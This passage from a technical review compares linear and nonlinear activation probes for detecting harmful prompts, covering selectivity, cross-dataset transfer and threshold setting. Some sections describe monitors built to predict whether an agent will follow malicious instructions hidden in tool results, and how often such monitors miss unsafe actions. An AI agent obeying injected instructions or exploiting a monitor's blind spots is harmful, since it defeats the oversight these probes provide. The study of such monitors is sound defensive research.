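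Linear probes were nearly as accurate as MLPs on two common tasks, tagging parts of speech and naming the grammatical relation between two given words. More complex probes were more accurate on full parsing, where the probe has to work out the structure of the whole sentence. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues conclude that the common tasks are too easy. Looking up each word's tag in a dictionary built from the training data gets 86% of English tags right. Similarly, a linear probe might match an MLP on a harm dataset only because most of the prompts are easy to classify.

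Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine a probe's quality and the effort needed to achieve it into a single measure, the number of bits a sender would need to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The bits needed for each label equal the probe's cross-entropy loss on it, so labels that the probe predicts well need few bits. In the online version, the probe trains on a first batch of labels, encodes the next batch, trains on both, and continues in this way through the dataset. A probe that needs many examples to learn uses more bits on the early batches, even if it becomes accurate in the end.

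Another version counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues object that this result depends on which weights the researcher assumes are likely before training. The online version uses only the probe's predictions, so it avoids this problem, and it can compare linear probes with MLPs. It would also suit a developer who has few labelled prompts and wants to know which kind of probe learns fastest.

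In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) started from a linear probe that arranges the words of a sentence so that the distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. They then made the distance measure nonlinear without adding parameters. With regularisation, the best nonlinear version did better than the linear probe in all six languages they tested. Extra parameters cannot explain this gain, so they infer that BERT encodes at least part of its knowledge of syntax nonlinearly.

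### Selectivity in newer models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) repeated the comparison of linear and MLP probes on 25 models, from BERT to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and in six languages. The probes had to identify a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. As in Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the control task assigned each word form a random label. Li and Subramani call the MLP's selectivity minus the linear probe's selectivity the linear separability gap. A negative gap means the linear probe was more selective.

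The gap was negative in most models and layers. The table gives results for English inflection halfway through four of the models, as percentages, with selectivity in brackets.

| Model | Linear probe | MLP probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 97.7 (55.6) | 98.3 (41.6) | −14.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 96.3 (56.5) | 97.0 (49.9) | −6.6 |
| Llama 8B | 97.4 (48.2) | 97.7 (41.4) | −6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 95.9 (58.9) | 95.6 (64.7) | +5.8 |

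Qwen2.5 1.5B was an exception, and so was Turkish, where the gap was positive for several families of models.

Li and Subramani take a negative gap as a sign that the MLP's extra capacity captures spurious correlations rather than linguistic structure, but I think their results support a weaker conclusion. The linear probe on Llama already gets 97.4% of inflections right, so another probe can gain at most 2.6 points on the real labels but much more on the random ones. When accuracy is this close to 100%, the gap mostly measures how well each probe memorises. The probes also differed in training loss as well as architecture, since the linear probe minimised squared error and the MLP minimised cross-entropy.

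The results for lexemes show that memorising can also be useful. The MLP identified 85.7% of lexemes from Llama's middle layer, compared with 79.6% for the linear probe, but it was less selective (7.9 against 14.6). Li and Subramani suspect that some of the MLP's extra accuracy comes from memorisation. A word form like "walked" nearly always has the same lexeme, so a probe that memorises the pair will usually be right the next time the word appears.

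### From grammar to harm

None of these experiments used harm labels, and the standard control task is not easily adapted to them. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, point out that the task works on words and does not apply when each text has a single label. A probe can memorise a word's random label and reuse it when the word appears in another sentence. Most prompts occur only once, so if each had its own random label, no kind of probe would do better than guessing on held-out prompts. Selectivity would then be accuracy minus a constant, and the more accurate probe would have the higher selectivity.

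A control for harm would have to give random labels to something that recurs across prompts, such as a topic or a jailbreak template. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for another task. Its probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when the researchers patch them into another run. Activations from early steps work more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the step. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same step. All 50 real probes they report had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B. In harm detection, shuffling labels within each topic would test whether a probe recognises anything beyond the topic.

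How much this matters depends on the probe's purpose. A probe that has learned the task is a problem for a researcher who wants to know what a language model encodes, because the result then partly describes the probe. A developer who wants to catch harmful prompts can still use such a probe, as long as it also works on new data. Hewitt and Liang's MLP scored 92.8% on random tags in sentences it had not trained on, because most of the words had appeared in its training data. Similarly, a harm probe that has memorised suspicious words can do well on held-out prompts from the same dataset and fail on a dataset with different wording.

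A developer cannot use selectivity to predict whether this will happen. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues note that it estimates the capacity of a family of probes under given training settings. It does not measure what the particular probe trained on the real labels has learned. An MLP able to memorise thousands of words may still have learned a rule that works on other datasets, and a linear probe with much less capacity may depend on the word "bomb".

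## Trained and tested on the same dataset

Oldfield et al. (ICLR 2026) trained linear, bilinear, MLP and polynomial probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on the dataset's held-out prompts. They used activations from the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, and the base models Qwen3-30B and Llama 3.2 3B.

Every probe took the prompt's mean-pooled activation as input. The MLP had almost the same number of parameters as the truncated polynomial classifier (TPC), so parameter count cannot explain a difference in their scores. For each language model, the researchers tried two layers and reported the one with the better validation score. The table gives F1 scores in per cent on about 1,700 test prompts, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds.

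| Language model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The TPC has the highest score on three models and the bilinear probe on the fourth, but no probe beats the linear one by more than 1.54 points. The choice of language model matters more, since the linear probe scores 4.8 points higher on Gemma than on Llama. An MLP with several hidden layers scores below the ordinary MLP on three of the four models, and only 0.07 points above it on Llama.

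### Validation gains and test gains

The nonlinear probes look considerably better on the validation set, which was a random fifth of WildGuardMix's training data. Each cell below shows the gain over the linear probe in F1 points, first on the validation set and then on the test set.

| Language model | Bilinear | MLP | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.27 / +0.76 | +0.48 / +0.46 | +0.51 / +0.83 |
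| Qwen3-30B | +1.33 / −0.66 | +1.80 / −0.05 | +1.85 / +0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.13 / +0.43 | +0.84 / +1.16 | +0.76 / +1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +1.60 / +1.54 | +2.02 / +0.53 | +2.08 / +1.24 |

On Qwen, the MLP gains 1.80 points on validation data and loses 0.05 on the test set. Averaged over the four models, the MLP's gain falls from 1.3 points on validation data to 0.5 on the test set, and the TPC's falls from 1.3 to 0.9. All the probes, including the linear ones, score 9 to 13 points lower on the test set than on validation data.

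Duplicate prompts may be part of the explanation. Rao and colleagues paired 17,821 of their training prompts with two responses each, a refusal and a compliant response, so a probe that reads only the prompt receives the same activation twice. If Oldfield and colleagues split the items at random without removing duplicates, about a third of the validation prompts also appeared in the training data. Memorising prompts would then raise the validation score, and in the previous section's control tasks, MLPs often memorised better than linear probes.

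The labels also come from different sources. Automatic tools, mainly GPT-4, labelled the training data, while people labelled the test set. When Rao and colleagues checked 500 of GPT-4's labels, human annotators agreed with its label for the prompt in 92% of cases. A flexible probe can learn GPT-4's systematic errors along with its correct judgements, and learning the errors improves the probe's score only on validation data.

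These labels also limit how much any probe can outscore the others. GPT-4 itself reaches an F1 of 87.9% on the test set, and WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier that Rao and colleagues fine-tuned on the full training set, reaches 88.9%. The linear probe on Gemma is already within a point of WildGuard. This test set might not distinguish a better probe from the others, because annotators disagree on so many of its prompts.

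Models not trained on WildGuardMix did worse. Using layer 40 of Gemma, Oldfield and colleagues measured 86.9% for the linear probe, 86.6% for GPT-4o mini with written instructions, and 76.9% for Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters). They caution that GPT-4o mini and Llama Guard 3 were not fine-tuned for WildGuardMix and that they put little effort into the instructions. WildGuard is about the same size as Llama Guard 3 but scores 12 points higher, so the probe's lead probably comes more from its training data than from its use of activations.

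### How much of the difference is noise?

Rao and colleagues count 1,699 prompts in the test set, 754 of them harmful. For a probe with 88% precision and recall, the standard error of F1 on a sample this size is about 0.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±1.7 points. Averaging over five seeds barely reduces this error, because every run uses the same test prompts.

Comparing two probes on the same prompts is more precise. Prompts that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, so the error depends on how many prompts only one of them classifies correctly. The paper doesn't report that number. If it were 5% of the test set, or 85 prompts, a difference would have to exceed about 1.2 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Three of the twelve test gains would exceed that: those of the bilinear probe and the TPC on Llama, and that of the TPC on gpt-oss. The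 MLP's gain on gpt-oss would fall just short. If the number were 10%, the threshold would be about 1.7 points and none of the gains would exceed it.

The two gains on Llama also depend on the layer. The main comparison considered only layers 16 and 20, and layer 16 did better. In the wider layer sweep, the linear probe and the TPC both had their best validation score at layer 12, where the TPC's gain on the test set is only 0.16 points, compared with 1.24 at layer 16. The sweep didn't include the bilinear probe, but that probe's 84.78% at layer 16 only matches the TPC's score at layer 12.

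Similarly, on Gemma, moving from layer 40 to layer 32 raised the linear probe's F1 by 1.17 points and the TPC's by only 0.36. The TPC's higher-order terms may partly compensate for a poorly chosen layer, which would help developers who cannot test every layer. Those who can may get most of the same benefit by choosing a better layer for a linear probe.

Some evidence still suggests that the TPC has a small advantage over the linear probe. It scored higher on all four models in the main comparison. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, it also scored 0.2 to 0.8 points higher at each of the five layers tested from 10 to 24. These results all use the same test set, so they are not independent. They also use a fixed threshold of 0.5, and a better-placed threshold could account for some of the gap. The true gain seems most likely to be somewhat less than one point.

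### Categories, rank and degree

The average gain is small, but gains were larger in some harm categories. On layer 40 of Gemma, the full TPC was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe in two of WildGuardMix's categories: private information about individuals, and social stereotypes and discrimination. It also beat the deeper MLP by up to 6 points in some categories.

The test set has only 81 harmful prompts about private information and 76 about stereotypes, so the gains amount to about 8 and 7 prompts. They are probably somewhat exaggerated, because Oldfield and colleagues picked out these categories after seeing the results for all of them. Still, 15 extra detections alone would raise the overall F1 by about 1.1 points, out of the TPC's total lead of 1.64 at this layer. Most of the advantage may therefore come from a few kinds of request.

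This could be because WildGuardMix's training set includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so that classifiers learn not to flag them. Examples are requests for the social security number of Captain Ahab from *Moby Dick* and for the address of the World Health Organization's main office. Whether such a request is harmful depends on both the kind of detail and the person or organisation it concerns. A probe with products can represent several such rules at once, as in the earlier home-address example. Nobody has checked whether the 15 prompts fit this pattern, for instance by swapping a real person for a fictional one.

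The TPC's settings made little difference within a broad range. Performance was fairly stable across 64 fifth-degree versions, which covered ranks of 32, 64, 128 and 256 on two datasets, four language models and two layers of each model. When training on Gemma continued up to the tenth degree, the scores levelled off. Adding a degree to the TPC or layers to the MLP sometimes lowered F1. If harm labels depended on elaborate combinations of many features, higher degrees should have kept improving the scores, provided the probe could learn those combinations from the available data.

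It is also hard to tell which combinations the TPC uses. Oldfield and colleagues broke down the quadratic version's score for the prompt "Provide me instructions for making a nuclear bomb", which was 18.11, far above the threshold. There are more than 14 million possible pairs of activation entries, and the two that raised the score most added only 0.005 each. Unlike an MLP's score, the TPC's can be broken down exactly, but the researchers acknowledge that people cannot easily interpret the result.

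### A much larger MLP

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a far bigger probe, a six-layer MLP with 12.6 million parameters. It reads the last token's activation at the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained and tested it separately on three datasets:

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (plain prompts only) | 99.7 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
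| BeaverTails | 84.1 | 81.4 | 82.7 |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 85.8 | 81.4 | 83.5 |

The paper reports no linear baseline, so its results cannot show what the six layers contribute. Khatri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that safety information is linearly separable in the model's activations. A deep MLP cannot establish this, because it could reach the same scores even if the information were not linearly separable.

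The 99.1% score on WildJailbreak is weak evidence of how well the probe detects jailbreaks, because the researchers kept only the roughly 100,000 prompts, out of 261,000, that make their request directly. Direct requests are easier to classify. On WildGuardMix's test set, WildGuard scored 91.7% on direct prompts and 85.5% on adversarial ones. A linear probe might also come close to 99% on the direct prompts, in which case the benchmark could not distinguish the two probe shapes.

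The paper describes the probe's input on BeaverTails as a prompt, although the labels also depend on the answer. F1 also makes weak detectors look good on this dataset, since one that flags everything scores 71%.

The probe compares best with larger classifiers on AEGIS 2.0, a collection of 26,000 exchanges between people and language models. It scores 83.5%, against 81.9% for WildGuard and 77.3% for Llama Guard 3. But the probe was trained on AEGIS 2.0's training split. A linear probe trained on the same split and activations would have been a more informative baseline.

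### With few labelled examples

WildGuardMix provides tens of thousands of training examples, but a developer who faces a new kind of misuse may have only a hundred, or as few as three. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted linear probes to 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a list of 520 direct harmful instructions, and 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

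The simplest probe subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one and uses the resulting vector as its weights. This takes less than a millisecond. Over 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, it reached an average AUROC of 0.975. A second probe starts from the same vector and adjusts it so that harmful prompts outscore harmless ones in as many pairs as possible. Its average AUROC was 0.982. (The paper's list of contributions credits the simple average with 0.982, but its detailed results give that figure to the adjusted vector.)

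The difference between the two probes is clear only at a fixed false-positive rate. At a rate of 1%, the adjusted probe caught 79.7% of harmful prompts and the simple one 70.6%. Both probes are linear and used the same 200 examples, so the training objective alone accounts for the 9-point gap, even though their weight vectors were only about 9 degrees apart on average. Comparisons of probe architectures that report only AUROC could miss an equally large difference.

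Llorente-Saguer also removed the simple probe's direction from the activations and retrained the adjusted probe on what was left. On the four instruction-tuned models, average AUROC fell to 0.598, close to chance. This suggests that a linear probe can find harm mainly along one direction. However, the procedure partly guarantees this result, because it makes the two groups' averages equal in the training examples, and a linear probe relies heavily on the difference between those averages. A quadratic probe could still detect a difference in how widely the two groups spread, but the experiment didn't include one.

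In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) reduced the number of positive training examples to between one and ten. They trained probes to recognise spam emails and dishonest answers, so their results apply to harm detection only by analogy. They asked whether a developer with few positive examples should use equally few negative ones or all the negatives available (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

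Using all of them worked better, raising the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the advantage nearly disappeared. Doubling the number of positive spam examples with text from GPT-4o mini improved the probes about as much as doubling it with real examples, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the generated text.

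Tyagi and Heimersheim tested no bilinear or MLP probes. Such probes would be hard to use in their set-up, because a developer with three positive examples cannot spare any for validation. For the same reason, they fixed the settings of their own probes in advance. A developer in this position could not repeat Oldfield and colleagues' search for the best settings of each nonlinear probe.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a broad test of logistic regression against an MLP on little data. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They trained both, along with three other ordinary classifiers, on activations from Gemma 2 9B, using between 2 and 1,024 examples. They also varied the proportion of positive examples from 5% to 95%.

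Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders improve probes. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a small number of active features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The main results therefore compare probes with and without these features and don't rank logistic regression against the MLP. In the experiments with mislabelled training data and with altered test prompts, where validation data would mislead, they used logistic regression to represent all the ordinary methods. They reasoned that a practitioner would fall back on whatever had worked best elsewhere. This suggests, indirectly, that logistic regression had done well.

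For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score. When they added sparse-autoencoder probes to the candidates, they picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. In any search over probe types, adding candidates makes it more likely that the one picked scored well on the validation data by chance. A developer who adds bilinear and MLP probes runs the same risk, especially with a small validation set.

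### Shortcuts that held-out prompts share

All AdvBench prompts end with a full stop, unlike most Alpaca instructions. Llorente-Saguer noticed that a rule based on punctuation alone would separate the two almost perfectly, and removed the final punctuation before training. Testing on held-out prompts from the same two sources would not have revealed the problem, because they have the same difference in punctuation. Differences in topic or phrasing between the sources are harder to remove, so the test set also included prompts from HarmBench, XSTest and a third outside collection.

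A simple probe can learn a shortcut as readily as a complex one. Kantamneni and colleagues found another shortcut in a task that asks whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. The ChatGPT texts ended more often with a full stop and the human ones with a space, and a single feature that responds mostly to punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. When they ran their logistic regression probe on ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, which showed that it had learned the same cue.

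WildGuardMix's test prompts come from the same process as most of its training prompts. GPT-4 wrote harmful requests from one set of instructions and harmless lookalikes from another, and a second procedure turned some of each into jailbreaks. If the two sets of instructions lead to different wording, a probe can score well on held-out prompts by detecting that difference instead of harm. Its score doesn't measure how well it would work on text from another source or text labelled by a different rule.

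Rao and colleagues' experiments with WildGuard show that a change in training data can affect performance on the classifier's own test set and on other datasets very differently. When they retrained it without the 1,888 prompts taken from real conversations, about 2% of the training data, F1 fell only from 88.9% to 88.7% on WildGuardMix's test set but by 10.3 points on ToxicChat. When they instead left out the direct synthetic prompts, F1 on WildGuardMix rose to 89.8%, so that test alone would have favored removing them, but the average over five other benchmarks fell from 86.1% to 83.6%.

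## Trained on one dataset, tested on another

Oldfield and colleagues also applied three of their WildGuardMix probes, without retraining, to ToxicChat, OpenAI-Moderation and the 200 plain requests in HarmBench. The probes read layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B and keep the threshold of 0.5. The MLP here is the deeper one, with several hidden layers. The table gives F1 in per cent, with scores on the WildGuardMix test set for comparison.

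| Probe | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | OpenAI-Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 86.86 | 46.27 | 66.27 |
| Deeper MLP | 87.76 | 52.97 | 67.39 |
| TPC | 88.50 | 57.66 | 69.02 |

All three probes score much lower on the new datasets, but the TPC's lead over the linear probe grows from 1.6 points on WildGuardMix to 2.8 on OpenAI-Moderation and 11.4 on ToxicChat. On HarmBench, which contains only harmful prompts, the linear probe misses two prompts, the deeper MLP misses one, and the TPC misses none.

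The comparison doesn't include a bilinear probe or an MLP with one hidden layer. Testing a bilinear probe would have shown whether squared terms alone explain the TPC's lead on ToxicChat. Nobody appears to have published a cross-dataset test of a bilinear probe for harmful content.

### Where the ToxicChat gap comes from

ToxicChat's test set has 5,083 prompts. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of prompts if 366 of them are toxic and 4,717 harmless:

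| Probe | Toxic prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 288 (78.69%) | 591 (12.53%) | 32.8% |
| Deeper MLP | 303 (82.79%) | 475 (10.07%) | 38.9% |
| TPC | 301 (82.24%) | 377 (7.99%) | 44.4% |

Harmless prompts outnumber toxic ones by 13 to 1, so the linear probe raises twice as many false flags as correct ones, even with a false-positive rate of 12.53%. The TPC catches 13 more toxic prompts than the linear probe and flags 214 fewer harmless ones.

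Nearly all of the gap in F1 comes from the false flags. If the linear probe caught the same 288 toxic prompts but flagged 377 harmless ones instead of 591, its F1 would rise from 46.3% to 55.9%. If it caught 301 toxic prompts and flagged the same 591 harmless ones, its F1 would rise only to 47.9%.

The gap is also larger because few of the test prompts are toxic. If half were toxic and the error rates stayed the same, the linear probe would have an F1 of 82.3% and the TPC 86.5%. That 4.2-point difference is still larger than the one on WildGuardMix.

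No threshold would let the linear probe reproduce the TPC's result. Raising the threshold above 0.5 could reduce false flags, but the probe would then catch at most 288 toxic prompts. Below 0.5, it would flag at least 591 harmless ones. The TPC must therefore rank some of these prompts better than the linear probe does.

We cannot tell how many of the 11.4 points come from better ranking and how many from a better-placed threshold. If a higher threshold cut the linear probe's recall to 65% and its false-positive rate to 4%, its F1 would be 60%, above the TPC's current score. The TPC might also improve with a different threshold. AUROC, or F1 at each probe's best threshold, would help separate the two effects, but Oldfield and colleagues report neither for these datasets.

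The deeper MLP's advantage is harder to interpret. On OpenAI-Moderation, it catches 22 more harmful texts than the linear probe but also flags 21 more harmless ones, so it classifies only one more text correctly out of 1,680. Lowering the linear probe's threshold might have the same effect. The TPC catches 24 more harmful texts than the linear probe and flags eight fewer harmless ones, which again suggests slightly better ranking.

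### When datasets disagree about harm

Oldfield and colleagues attribute the low precision mainly to different rules for what counts as harmful. They list prompts that ToxicChat labels harmless but that both the TPC and the deeper MLP flag. One asks for a love story in which the girl dies, another for bikini wallpapers, and a third for a profane, humorous paragraph on why drinking before skydiving is a bad idea. They consider these flags reasonable.

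The examples were picked by hand, so we don't know how many of the hundreds of false flags are like them. If most are, the TPC's advantage is harder to interpret. A probe that flags fewer of these prompts matches the ToxicChat annotators' labels more often, but it may be no better at applying the rule it learned from WildGuardMix.

The linear probe must flag at least 214 prompts labelled harmless in ToxicChat that the TPC does not. Annotators could relabel these prompts under WildGuardMix's rule to check whether most of them are harmless, in which case the TPC avoided real mistakes. If most were judged harmful, the TPC's higher F1 on ToxicChat would partly come from failing to detect harmful prompts.

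Training data can matter as much as the type of probe. Leaving real conversations out of the WildGuard classifier's training data lowered its F1 on ToxicChat by 10.3 points, nearly as much as the gap between the linear probe and the TPC.

### When the ranking transfers but the threshold does not

Tsatsos (2026) measured ranking and thresholds separately in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained linear probes on activations from four base models, using the 450 prompts in XSTest, which matches its safe prompts with unsafe ones that contain the same alarming words, such as "kill". To score the probes on XSTest itself, he held out one type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterpart, trained on the rest, and repeated this for all eight such groups.

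He then tested the probes on 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench and 1,319 that sound harmful but are labelled harmless. The last three columns of the table give percentages of OR-Bench prompts. The default threshold is an estimated probability of 0.5, and the XSTest threshold is the score at which a probe flags 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts.

| Base model | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Toxic flagged, default | Harmless flagged, default | Toxic flagged, XSTest threshold |
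|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67 | 29 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59 | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70 | 42 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81 | 29 | 34 |

The probes rank prompts less accurately on OR-Bench, where AUROC falls by 0.09 to 0.24 but stays well above chance. But the threshold catches only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts, when a developer would have expected it to catch 90%.

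The drop from 90% probably exaggerates the effect of changing datasets, because the 90% may have been measured on prompts that the probe trained on. The XSTest threshold catches fewer toxic prompts than the default, so it must be higher, and more than 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts must have scored above the default. An AUROC of about 0.9 would suggest closer to 80% for held-out prompts, but more than 90% is unsurprising for training prompts, because a hyperplane in thousands of dimensions can fit 450 prompts perfectly. If Tsatsos set the threshold on training prompts, it would also have been too strict for new prompts in the style of XSTest.

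The results at the default threshold don't have this problem. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. AUROC also rose, to between 0.944 and 0.998, when Tsatsos compared the same toxic prompts with the Alpaca instructions instead. A developer whose users often ask about crime, medicine or security would therefore see many more false alarms than a test on everyday instructions suggests.

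Changing the language model makes it easier to separate ranking from thresholds, because the test prompts stay the same. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base model. The change in AUROC on OR-Bench ranged from −0.015 to +0.042, but the share of harmless, alarming-sounding prompts that the probes flagged rose to between 38% and 68%. A probe can therefore keep working on a closely related successor model if the developer sets a new threshold.

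Tsatsos also trained classifiers on the text alone. The best one applies logistic regression to counts of three- to five-character sequences. Its AUROC was 0.728 on XSTest, 0.15 to 0.20 below the probes, and 0.640 on OR-Bench, 0.03 to 0.20 below them. On OR-Bench, the 95% intervals of the Llama probe and the text classifier overlap, so that probe may have learned little about harm in these prompts beyond what a spelling-based classifier can learn from the same 450 examples.

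Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, report an even larger drop in accuracy. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data and lost 15 to 99 percentage points on new data. The researchers attribute the drop to superficial patterns, which the next section examines. However, a probe with accuracy near zero may still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. On a test set with only harmful prompts, it gets 0% if it scores all of them below the threshold.

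### Setting a new threshold

Thresholds can also fail when a developer sets them on separate calibration data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent may encounter malicious instructions in tool results. The monitors predicted whether the agent would follow those instructions. Gao set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 10%, but the rate on test cases was 18.7% for a monitor that read activations and 20.0% for one that also used the visible text.

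Another activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent acted unsafely. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and one alarm during a safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. This test is stricter than scoring single prompts, so the rates can't be compared with those from OR-Bench.

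Setting a new threshold requires only harmless examples. The simplest method is to score a random sample of harmless prompts and use the highest score as the threshold. If more than 5% of harmless traffic scored above that threshold, the chance that all *m* prompts in the sample scored at or below it would be less than 0.95 to the power *m*. For 59 prompts this bound is 4.8%, so Gao gives 59 as the minimum sample size for 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 5%.

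By the same formula, a limit of 1% takes 299 prompts and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. The invented probe in the first section needed a rate of about 0.09% to keep false alarms down to one per harmful request caught. A developer with real traffic can easily collect a few thousand requests, although someone has to check that they are harmless. The guarantee applies only while new traffic resembles the sample, and it doesn't cover how many harmful requests the probe will still catch.

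### Synthetic and small training sets

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on more realistic ones. The probes use activations from Llama 3.3 70B to detect high-stakes conversations rather than harmful requests. The variants include an attention probe, one that gives high-scoring tokens more weight, and one that averages scores over a moving window and keeps the highest average. These differ in how they combine tokens, so comparing them gives evidence about pooling but little about the value of squared terms or hidden layers.

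A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful or high-stakes inputs. In Gao's results on Models Under Pressure, a benchmark that also concerns high-stakes inputs, a monitor that combined activations with visible text reached an AUROC of 0.957. It detected 64.2% of high-stakes inputs at a threshold set for 5% false alarms and 74.2% at one set for 10%.

Probes trained on very small datasets may transfer worse. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each narrow kind of harm, such as employment scams or racial hate. Each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones from Alpaca. Their average accuracy was 0.90 on held-out data of the same kind, but 0.65 on a mixture of 100 HarmBench prompts and 100 school maths problems from GSM8K.

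The two figures describe different classifiers as well as different datasets. The first is an average over probes that each detect a different kind of harm. For the second, Shah and colleagues combined all 55 probes by taking the highest score. In the earliest and latest layers, the combined classifier mostly failed by passing harmful prompts as safe, although taking the highest of 55 scores might be expected to cause many false alarms. Its accuracy on HarmBench was high in the middle layers, so a developer who had chosen the layer well would have done better than 0.65.

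Oldfield and colleagues' linear probe caught 198 of 200 HarmBench prompts after training on tens of thousands of examples. The two studies also differ in language model, layer and threshold, so we cannot attribute the whole difference in results to the amount of training data. But both used linear probes, so linearity alone cannot explain the other study's poor result.

### Does a more flexible probe transfer better?

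*Latent Undertow* (2026) comes closest to a broad test of probe types on unseen datasets. It uses 29 datasets, each with between 25 and about 15,000 examples, and trains every probe on 28 of them and tests it on the one left out. The probes include linear probes, an MLP, an attention probe and MultiMax, which resembles the attention probe but uses maxima instead of weighted averages.

The more complex probes generally did better, but the order changed from one dataset to the next. On InjecAgent, which tests agents against malicious instructions hidden in tool results, a linear probe had the highest recall and MultiMax the lowest. The standard deviation of accuracy across left-out datasets was 0.25 to 0.30, compared with about 0.01 when training and test examples came from the same mixture. The test dataset therefore mattered much more than the type of probe. The linear probes also appear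 to use only the last token or the last 16 tokens, and the others to use every token, so some of the complex probes' advantage may come from the additional tokens.

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), a linear probe did better than two MLP probes at detecting from a model's activations that it had been exposed to hidden instructions. On held-out data, the linear probe's AUROC averaged 0.964 over four layers and was never below 0.948. The standard MLP reached at most 0.947 at any of those layers, and a residual MLP, which adds the output of a hidden layer back to its input, averaged 0.897. However, all the probes used the same learning rate and ten passes through the training data, which may have suited the linear probe better. Oldfield and colleagues, by contrast, tuned each type of probe separately.

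Two studies outside safety compare linear and MLP probes under better-defined shifts. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four language models to recognise whether the answer to a medical exam question is correct. They rewrote the questions in four styles, trained on the textbook style and tested on all four. The linear probe's AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 on the other three styles. It fell by only 0.03 when the medical specialty changed, but by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other collections of exam questions.

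An MLP with one hidden layer scored an average of 0.037 higher than the linear probe across the four styles. Mishra and colleagues consider this negligible because the 95% intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 combinations of model and style. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence that two probes are equal, and they tested the MLP only at the layers where the linear probe worked best. The MLP's true advantage may be small, but it probably isn't zero. The comparison does not cover the other two collections, where the linear probe's score fell most.

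Clinical notes were the hardest style because they are full of abbreviations and sentence fragments. The simplest probe, whose weights are the difference between two average activations, did best on them, beating logistic regression by 0.070. Logistic regression may have fitted the textbook style too closely.

When Mishra and colleagues trained the linear probe on equal shares of all four styles, without increasing the number of training facts, its AUROC on the three non-textbook styles also rose, by an average of 0.061.

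Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tested how well probes work when the dataset changes. Their probes used activations from seven embedding models to grade language learners' essays on the European scale, which starts at A1. The essays came from nine collections in seven languages. They measured agreement with the official grades by weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

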